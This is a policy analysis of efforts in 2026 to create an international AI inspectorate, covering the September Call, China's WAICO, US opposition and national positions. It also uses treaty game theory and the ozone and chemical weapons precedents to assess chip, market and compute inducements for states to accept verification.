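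2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating an international institution". Its tasks would be to set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

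The last request comes closest to official support for an AI inspectorate, but its wording is cautious. Agreeing to explore an institution does not commit a government to creating one. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or publishing test methods for national agencies to use.

Capability thresholds are also hard to enforce. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, so somebody has to test models to know when one has crossed it, and such tests are the weakest evidence an inspector can get. A threshold set in compute would be much easier to enforce, though it would track the danger less closely.

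Press reports disagree about who signed. The Finnish page lists Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, plus the European Commission. This matches the count of 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

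France is not on the Finnish list. Stanciuc also found the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India missing. The Commission's signature does not commit the EU's 27 members, only eight of which signed for themselves. Other leaders can still endorse the Call.

The twenty signatories have little of what an inspector would want to see. Most AI compute is in the United States and China, and the signatories share the remaining 18% or so with every other country. They are therefore mostly asking for inspection of other countries' companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, began with a draft by the two states that had the most nuclear weapons.

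### China's organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is further along because it has a founding agreement, which 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

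Eight more states signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records those signatures, which brought the total to at least 37.

According to an article-by-article review by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its tasks are to match supply with demand among its members, help them build AI capacity, and align their strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to support scientific cooperation and open-source AI, promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, and cooperate with other international bodies.

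None of those functions involves declarations, monitoring or inspection. Members could try to add an inspectorate later, since the governing Council can set up subsidiary bodies, but a reluctant member could object that the agreement doesn't provide for one. Even the IAEA's undemanding statute provided for safeguards on projects the agency assisted, and Magliveras describes nothing comparable in the Shanghai agreement.

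Joining is easy because any state may apply and the agreement sets no criteria, though the Council must approve each application. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice. Annual dues follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The organisation can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Such funding would create a conflict of interest if the organisation ever had to inspect a donor.

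The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, far fewer than the nuclear and chemical treaties needed. This low threshold lets the organisation open quickly, but Magliveras worries that a handful of states could run it.

Magliveras's worry is reasonable, but his arithmetic is slightly off. The Council decides by consensus. If that fails "after every effort", a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. Magliveras concludes that 13 votes would carry a decision in a Council of 29 members, and one vote in a Council of three. The table gives the correct figures, assuming everyone present votes.

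| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |

Abstentions could lower these numbers, because international bodies usually don't count abstainers as "present and voting". With one abstention at minimum attendance, Magliveras's figures of 13 and one would be right. In either case, fewer than half of the 29 founders could bind the rest.

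Every member sits on the Council. The IAEA's Board reserves seats for the most advanced nuclear states, but Magliveras describes no such seats for the leading AI states.

Magliveras doubts that Western governments will join, partly because they have their own rules. One of his examples is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which he says none have ratified. No state has, but the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The database also records Albania's signature in June, which brought the signatories to twenty states and the EU.

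Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reported in 2024, when the convention opened for signature, that it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification doesn't count toward those three because the EU is not a member, so all three are still needed. The convention has no inspectors. Georgia has signed both this convention and the Shanghai agreement, so governments evidently don't have to choose between them.

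### The American objection

France used its Security Council presidency to convene a meeting on 23 September, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, including expertise that can do harm, which would bring AI within the Council's remit.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, disagreed. He said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. This goes further than declining to join a body, since it treats the discussions that might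 produce one as a risk. But he told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in AI's benefits.

Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had set out the alternative in June at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Governments should look at AI "through the lens of opportunity", he said, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that countries should seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships among free-market economies rather than try to build every layer of the technology at home. He presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity to accompany the idea.

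President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a stance that Gold (2026) contrasted even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. Trump later softened his tone a little, saying in early November that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

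American policy has changed before. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened in September 2024, though it has not ratified it. The present objection may therefore end with the current administration. It could also last longer, since a later president would still have to persuade the Senate to accept a binding inspection treaty.

### China's position and the incident deal

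China called for shared global governance at the same Security Council meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework.

China therefore sounds much closer to the twenty signatories than the United States does, though it did not sign their appeal. How close it is would depend on what oversight involved, since a government can favour oversight in general and still refuse to let foreigners count the chips in its data centres. The organisation that China designed coordinates rules and shares technology, but does not ask countries to open their facilities to inspection.

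The two powers have nevertheless reached what the Center on International Cooperation describes as "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents", which it contrasts with the coalitions of like-minded states and with the UN processes open to everyone. Such a deal is much less demanding than safeguards, because it concerns things that have already gone wrong and need not let any outsider into a data centre. But it depends on both sides meaning the same thing by "incident". The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the world still needed a common definition.

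The deal does show that the United States does not object to every agreement with Beijing. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, had argued in July that the major powers were beginning to converge on the most catastrophic dangers while competing over nearly everything else. The deal does not settle whether either country would gain by going on to inspections. So far the two have dealt with each other directly, which gives other states no part in the arrangement.

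### What developing countries asked for

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the September meetings. Some speakers wanted a larger part in writing the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in the rules, and tied this to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo made a similar connection to its cobalt and backed a proposed fund to build AI capacity. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

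Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The fear is that a few countries or companies would reach the frontier and then support a rule that stops anyone else from getting there. Non-nuclear states have made much the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades. Pakistan never signed that treaty, but it is a founding member of WAICO.

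India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and deployment strategies. That does not rule out an international body. A registry of large data centres might be compatible with that right, but a body with power to stop a training run would be much harder to reconcile with it. Jaishankar also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the global South, which suggests India expects to supply the technology as well as receive it.

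Nigeria objected to the emphasis on danger. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Tinubu's statement. Shettima accepted that people could use AI to wage war but pointed to what it could do for health care, schools and farming. A government with that outlook might well join a body that offered practical help, but it would be unlikely to join out of fear of frontier models.

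Türkiye wanted the most formal outcome. President Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI and said a common legal framework was long overdue. Magliveras had written that there was no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. Although one president's speech is not a treaty negotiation, that statement is no longer quite right.

The governments that gave these speeches don't form a bloc. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan have signed both the Call and the Shanghai agreement. They may just want to take part wherever rules are being written. Signing commits them to little, since neither document requires them to admit an inspector.

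### Argentina's case against regulation

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to regulation itself. He told the General Assembly that giving governments control over AI innovation meant giving some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He said Argentina would limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, offer tax incentives, and commit not to regulate pre-emptively.

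Milei's argument is broader than the American one because it applies to national regulators too. Kratsios spoke against a global structure, a position that leaves governments free to regulate at home. Milei's argument is also meant to attract investors. Argentina has little frontier compute today, so its absence would barely reduce an inspectorate's coverage. Its absence could matter more after an agreement, because a country that promises not to regulate could become what Belfield calls a compute haven.

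### What the United Nations has set up

Two UN bodies already include every member state in some way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all governments a forum to discuss it. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. All 193 members were invited to the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026, where participants had the panel's first report to work from, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). According to the United Nations, the panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The Dialogue's next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

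Neither body can inspect anything, and Magliveras argues that neither can lead to binding law. The Dialogue already has the near-universal participation sought for an inspectorate, but it achieved this by requiring nothing of its participants.

On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest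 responsibility.

A year is very little time to agree on a treaty, given that the chemical weapons treaty took thirteen years to negotiate, and one of today's two leading AI powers opposes the whole idea. A much looser framework, such as a set of shared test methods that governments adopt voluntarily, might be possible by November 2027.

Although the Bridgetown summit was about safety, many of its participants' requests were for access, a different emphasis from the Secretary-General's. The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. It also proposed regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

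### Standards without a new inspectorate

Some governments and companies want common rules for frontier AI but have not asked for a body to enforce them. Britain is the clearest case. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards, but Britain did not sign the September Call. In a cooperation statement with Norway, one of the Call's two sponsors, ministers agreed to share testing practice and promote "more complementary and interoperable" governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not mention a new institution.

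Japan and South Korea raised initiatives that have little to do with verification. Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, through which it and other governments had already drawn up principles and a code of conduct for generative AI. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub meant to give every country access to AI's basic benefits.

Canada has gone further than signing the Call. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a global body for "technology stability" that would help set norms and limits, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

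The leading companies have changed which countries they would include, and the coalition they proposed at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 would have been a group of allies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called there for a formal international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyse AI capabilities and risks impartially. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation on access to frontier models, joint responses to cyber and bioterrorism risks, and a trade framework for chips that would exclude China. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*.

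Three months later both men addressed the Security Council, with China present. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei now proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Altman asked for common standards and for fast, accurate incident reporting. The audience may explain some of the change. Still, Amodei's September proposal includes verification between states, which is more than most governments have asked for.

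France took a different approach with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

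Finland joined the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, according to Teige (2026) in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. The declaration states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026; Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Its main novelty is that companies signed alongside governments, which an ordinary treaty would not allow.

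### Where the positions stand

Twenty countries back the September Call, and at least 37 have signed the Shanghai agreement. At least three states are on both lists, so the known signatories number at most 54, about 28% of the UN's members. They have at most 28% of the world's AI compute, because the United States has 72% and has signed neither. The signatories have agreed only to explore an institution or to cooperate in one that does not inspect. The table gives the public positions of governments and companies as of early December 2026.

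| Government or group | What it has joined or would support | What it objects to or has stayed out of |
|---|---|---|
| The Call's twenty countries and the European Commission | Exploring an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | A wider gap between countries in access to AI |
| United States | Partnerships with allies; a narrow incident deal with China | Any new global governance structure |
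| China | WAICO; oversight within a UN framework; the incident deal | Has not signed the September Call or the Paris Call |
| Russia | WAICO, as a founder | Has not signed the September Call |
| Britain | A single set of global standards, pursued through the G20 | Had not signed the September Call at its launch |
| France | The Paris Call; Security Council debate on AI risks | Had not signed the September Call at its launch |
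| Japan | The Hiroshima AI Process | Had not signed the September Call at its launch |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI; the September Call | Further delay in agreeing a legal framework |
| Barbados | A framework that all states help to write; shared computing power | Rules made without small states |
| South Africa | Both WAICO and the September Call | Rules made without Africa |
| Pakistan | WAICO; takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously | Slowing AI as a way to control who gets it |
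| India | Partnerships with the global South | Interference with each nation's choice of models and strategy |
| Nigeria | AI for health care, education, farming and government | Policy led by fear of the technology |
| Argentina | Tax incentives and limited liability for AI companies | Regulation in advance of harm |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Common testing standards and incident reporting; for Anthropic, also verification between states | Anthropic wanted China left out of a chip trade framework in June |

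## What would make most states join?

A state can benefit from AI safeguards without accepting any itself. If inspectors stopped a dangerous training run in a country with large data centres, people everywhere would be safer, including those in states that had paid nothing and admitted no inspectors. Economists call such states free riders. Most states have little frontier AI to restrain and could easily free ride. They are likely to join only if members get something that outsiders cannot.

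### Why voluntary treaties tend to stay small

There is no world government to force states to join a treaty or stay in one, so the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that hold together through self-interest alone. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He concluded that such treaties can usually achieve little.

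In a simple version of the model, each state that accepts AI safeguards gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, and gives up 3.5 to do so. If all 193 UN members joined, each would receive 193 and give up 3.5, a net gain of 189.5. But a state gets back only 1 of the 3.5 it gives up, so if its decision doesn't change what the others do, it is 2.5 better off outside.

Some states would still cooperate. Three states acting together would each receive 3 and contribute 3.5, so they wouldn't act. Four would each receive 4, for a net gain of 0.5. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then be contributing at a loss and would stop, and the leaver would lose its 0.5. A fifth state would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 without contributing, because the first four will carry on without it. The treaty therefore stops at four members, and each of the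 189 free riders gains eight times as much as a member.

The group holds together because its members would cut back if one of them left. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this as an implicit carrot and stick, though members also hurt themselves by cutting back. The group doesn't get any larger when there are more states. In an example from *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, the stable group has three members however many states there are.

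Real states are not identical, and many treaties have more than four members. The model is most useful for showing that a large membership needs an explanation. Either the treaty places very little burden on its members, or they get something from it that outsiders don't.

### The tipping point

Now suppose that members also trade something with each other that they deny to everyone else, and that this is worth 0.05 to a state for each member already in. Joining pays when

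members-only gain × number of existing members > cost − own benefit.

The right-hand side is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so a state breaks even by joining when 50 others are members. Above 50, a state does better by joining, and each new member increases that advantage, so all the others join. Below 50, members do better by leaving, and the treaty shrinks back towards the original four. If the members-only gain falls to 0.02, the tipping point rises to 125.

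The same sum shows what other changes would do:

| Members-only gain and other conditions | Existing members needed for joining to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.05 per member | 50 |
| 0.02 per member | 125 |
| 0.05 per member, plus a payment of 1 to each state that joins | 30 |
| 0.05 per member, but each outsider retaliates, costing every member 0.02 | 91 |
| 0.013 per member or less | No number is enough |

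Payments and exclusion therefore work well together. A weakness of payments alone, as Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, is that someone has to make sure the payers keep paying. Rich states that don't want to restrain themselves don't want to pay others for restraint either.

The retaliation row matters because excluded states usually respond. Barrett and Dannenberg criticise an earlier proposal for a "climate club", which would have put tariffs on outsiders, for assuming that the outsiders had promised beforehand not to retaliate. They find that exclusion is less likely to work without that promise. Even where it could work, states may stay out because each doubts that enough others will join.

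Barrett and Dannenberg also tested this in a laboratory, where groups of players voted on whether to make trade depend on contributing to a common good. Under one rule, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, while under the other, the link took effect only if the votes reached the tipping point. Players tried the link more often under the first rule, but it also failed more often, and they were better off overall under the second.

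An AI treaty could copy the second rule through its entry-into-force clause. In the example with a tipping point of 50, the clause would require 51 ratifications, and no state would bear any burden before then. The Shanghai organisation needs only three ratifications, which is harmless while membership requires so little. If an inspectorate opened with three members, they would bear the burden of making every other state safer, with no assurance that others would join.

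### The Montreal Protocol

The best evidence for a tipping point comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, and by September 2009 every UN member had joined.

Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. The treaty also restricted trade in products containing CFCs. The negotiators had also planned to ban goods made *using* CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but experts judged this impracticable and the parties never adopted it, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

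The threat was credible because carrying it out would have helped the states that made it. If members had cut production but kept trading freely with outsiders, factories could have moved to non-member states, which the ban would have prevented. Barrett writes that the threat was enough, so members never had to impose the restrictions. As membership grew, the market left to outsiders shrank. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point that all but forced the rest to join.

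Two clauses in the trade article are relevant to drafting an AI treaty. In the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, one clause lets members trade with a non-member that they have found to be in full compliance and that has submitted its data. The other defines "non-party" separately for each chemical. A state that accepted the original limits but not a later addition counted as an outsider for the added chemical, so the trade threat applied again when the parties extended the treaty.

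Developing countries also got easier initial limits and, from 1990, a Multilateral Fund that covered their compliance costs. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007.

The joining dates give some evidence that both the trade threat and the fund mattered. Brazil and Chile joined in March 1990, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, two months after the import ban began and three months before the parties agreed on the fund. China joined in June 1991, and India, which had been planning to make and use more CFCs, joined in 1992. Both large holdouts joined only once money was available, although the export ban was also approaching.

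Wagner (2016) estimated from ratification dates that some states' decisions sped up others'. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this effect to the trade restrictions. Wagner's result is the strongest statistical evidence for the tipping-point account, though dates alone show that states followed one another more clearly than they show why.

Others think the threat mattered less. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* emphasises that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, and that for most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs. Some influential states had reason to act whatever others did. According to the OECD, the United States had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols as early as 1978. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits equity, flexibility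 and accountability.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. In the model, a state whose own benefit exceeds its cost needs no inducement to join, and the United States was probably in that position. The threat and the fund mattered for other states. Barrett calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, partly because the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the replacements. An AI developer that stopped a training run would have no such substitute to sell.

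### The ban on trading chemicals with outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention used the same device on a smaller scale. Its rules on trade with non-members differ for each of its three lists of chemicals:

1. Members have been unable to transfer chemicals on the first list, which includes nerve agents, to non-members since the convention took effect in April 1997.
2. A ban on trading second-list chemicals with non-members followed on 29 April 2000. One of these is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes and which is also an ingredient of mustard gas.
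3. Members may still sell third-list chemicals to outsiders, but only with a certificate from the buyer's government about their use. Phosgene, which the plastics industry uses in very large quantities, is on this list.

The clearest effect was in the United States. American chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales, and they lobbied for the treaty even though it would bring inspectors into their own plants. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Trade was one of several arguments, but it won the regulated industry's support.

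For most other states, the ban probably mattered less. Many small countries joined years after the second-list ban began, and they had never traded much in those chemicals. Israel and Egypt have put up with the restrictions for more than 25 years. Such a trade ban can influence a government that has an industry to protect and no strong security reason to stay out.

### Chips

For AI, which states joined would matter more than how many. A handful of members with chip industries could offer a newcomer far more than fifty without them. According to Belfield, the key suppliers of advanced AI chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If these five agreed on a common rule, most other states might reach their tipping point at once.

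Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny advanced chips to states that failed an agency's safeguards, would be that rule. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports in a similar way, and sets out four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
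2. Suppliers keep a record of each chip's custody, and auditors check a sample.
3. New chips carry security features, which could include a way to verify their location or limit how many can work together.
4. The parties withhold chips from states outside the safeguards system, and reconsider if a state comes into compliance.

The rule would affect very few products. Belfield and co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. These AI chips also go out of date quickly, so a state that stockpiled them and then left the agreement couldn't expect to keep up.

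Suppliers would lose the most, because they would give up sales and might face retaliation. Several governments have already linked their say in AI rules to their supply of minerals that chip and battery makers need. But the suppliers would get some of the protection that made the ozone threat credible, because refusing chips to a compute haven would stop developers from moving dangerous work there.

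The United States and its allies already withhold chips, having begun with controls on China in October 2022. A further American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule is an attempt to control rented computing as well as shipped hardware. But these controls don't give a state any reason to accept inspection, because inspection wouldn't restore its access, as it would under Belfield's agreement.

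### Access to markets

The scheme that Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 relies mainly on import restrictions. An International AI Organization would certify that a country's laws and regulators met minimum standards, and members would admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that uncertified countries would lose valuable trade relationships. Members could also refuse to sell them chips and models.

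Aviation already works roughly like this. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground airlines itself. The United States separately assesses countries against the same standards and can bar a failing country's airlines. In shipping, ports can similarly detain or turn away vessels from states that fall short.

In the stronger version, a country would have to adopt the import and export restrictions itself to get its certificate. This addresses a common weakness of sanctions, where each government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. But the requirement also makes the arrangement more fragile. If one or two of the largest markets left, certification would lose much of its value and other states might follow, with each departure giving the rest less reason to stay.

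Border officials can stop an aircraft or a drum of CFCs much more easily than a piece of software. A government could identify an AI service that runs in an uncertified country and order its own companies not to buy it. Code or designs made with an uncertified model would be harder to block, since they may look like any others. The ozone negotiators faced the same problem with goods made *using* CFCs and gave up on banning them.

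Market access also gives little leverage over states that have no AI products to sell. France, South Korea and India would have companies to protect, but Lesotho would lose almost no exports by staying uncertified.

### Computing power, models, training and warnings

States without an AI industry are more likely to respond to benefits they can use, such as a shared compute pool. This is a data centre, or time on one, that members can use for research, health or public services. The Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools but did not tie them to inspection. A pool of 10,000 H100 chips would cost around $310 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, before buildings and electricity. The $2.27 billion that rich countries had put into the ozone fund by 2007 would buy roughly 73,000 chips at that price.

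A pool gives the operator more control than shipping chips to members would, because closing an account is much easier than recovering hardware. The operator can also see who is using the pool and how much. But somebody has to pay to replace the chips every few years as they age.

Access to models is harder to use as an inducement, because people in most countries can already buy it. A handful of companies, most of them American, control the strongest models, and they would lose customers if they cut off non-member states. They could instead offer member governments something new, such as access to unreleased models for finding flaws in their hospital or electricity systems. This would require little computing power, but each additional government with access is another place from which a model or its abilities could leak.

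Training is the cheapest inducement apart from warnings. In the Trager scheme, a country without the staff to regulate AI companies could ask the organisation to monitor them, and could get help building its own regulator. After a 2016 audit found serious problems with aviation oversight in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. Similar help has drawn small states into the IAEA. An AI body could restrict such help to members without much harm to anyone else's safety, but it would lose the chance to improve regulation where it was weakest.

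Companies or governments could limit warnings about AI incidents to members, but a threat to do so wouldn't be very credible. Warnings cost almost nothing to send, and if a non-member's hospitals or banks stayed open to attack, intruders could use them to reach members' systems. A sensible compromise would be to send basic warnings to every state and give only members the technical detail and a team to help with repairs.

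| Inducement | Who controls it | Main cost | Can members withhold it from outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few companies in five or so jurisdictions | Lost sales, tracking, retaliation | Largely, apart from smuggling and rival suppliers |
| Market access | Governments of large markets | Fewer products, trade disputes | Partly; hosted services more easily than AI-made goods |
| Shared compute pools | Whoever funds and runs them | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a mid-sized pool, then replacement | Yes, by closing accounts |
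| Model access | Leading AI companies and their governments | Lost customers, or the risk of leaks | For early access, yes; for ordinary products, poorly |
| Training | The body and its richer members | Staff and travel | Yes |
| Incident warnings | Companies and governments that find the problem | Very little | In theory, but at members' own risk |

No single item on this list would persuade every state to join. Chips matter most to states that plan large data centres, such as those in the Gulf, and market access matters most to states with AI companies. Training and shared computing would probably do more for the hundred or so states that have neither such plans nor AI companies.

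### How quickly the inducements lose value

The value of an inducement depends on the gap between what members get and what outsiders can find elsewhere. For AI models, that gap is small. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, according to a calculation in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A state that lost access to the closed models would therefore lose about three months of progress. The gap is wider for cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), so early access for defence is one of the better inducements.

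Prices are also falling. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today will cost about eight cents in a year. A state outside the body that can't afford a capability now may only have to wait, and subsidised access to last year's models will be a poor reward for joining.

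Access to chips is a more lasting incentive, because a state still needs large numbers of them to train new models or serve many users. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The article relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, losing those chips would seriously slow even a leading developer in a country with its own chip industry.

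Belfield wrote in September 2024 that chip smuggling was fairly insignificant and that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. The first claim now looks wrong, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have supplied a large part of China's computing power. A smaller country that refused to join would need far fewer chips. The claim about China's supply chain still looks reasonable for the most advanced chips, but a country that refused to join may not need those. If China stayed outside a chip agreement and exported weaker chips, members could deny outsiders only the advantage of better ones.

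In the worked example, the members-only gain falls from 0.05 to 0.02. A treaty with 80 members would go from well past its tipping point to well short of it, with no change to its text. An AI body would do better to offer benefits it can renew, such as each new generation of chips or continuing help with security, than a single transfer of technology when a state joins.

### When conditional access looks like coercion

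Most governments can buy at least some advanced chips today without joining anything. If suppliers made those sales depend on inspection, they would be taking away existing access and offering it back with conditions. The model assigns the same value to a reward for members and a penalty for outsiders, but governments would not see the two as equivalent. Pakistan's complaint about "gatekeeping" suggests that many governments would describe the inspection requirement that way.

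Barrett saw two difficulties with severe trade penalties. Harsher penalties are less credible, because imposing them hurts the states that threatened them. They also raise the question of who has the right to decide what another country ought to do, and if the underlying agreement seems unfair, they may only start a trade war. Belfield concedes that his plan could look like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between states that may hold a dangerous technology and states that may not. He expects resentment from big chip importers that lack strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates have since signed the call to explore an international institution, but without any condition on their chip supply.

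Scher and colleagues are more confident that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure where possible and using economic sanctions where necessary. They may be right about which states would sign. But states that joined under threat of sanctions would have less reason to volunteer information, and inspectors depend on declarations to know where to look. Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, for example, was incomplete.

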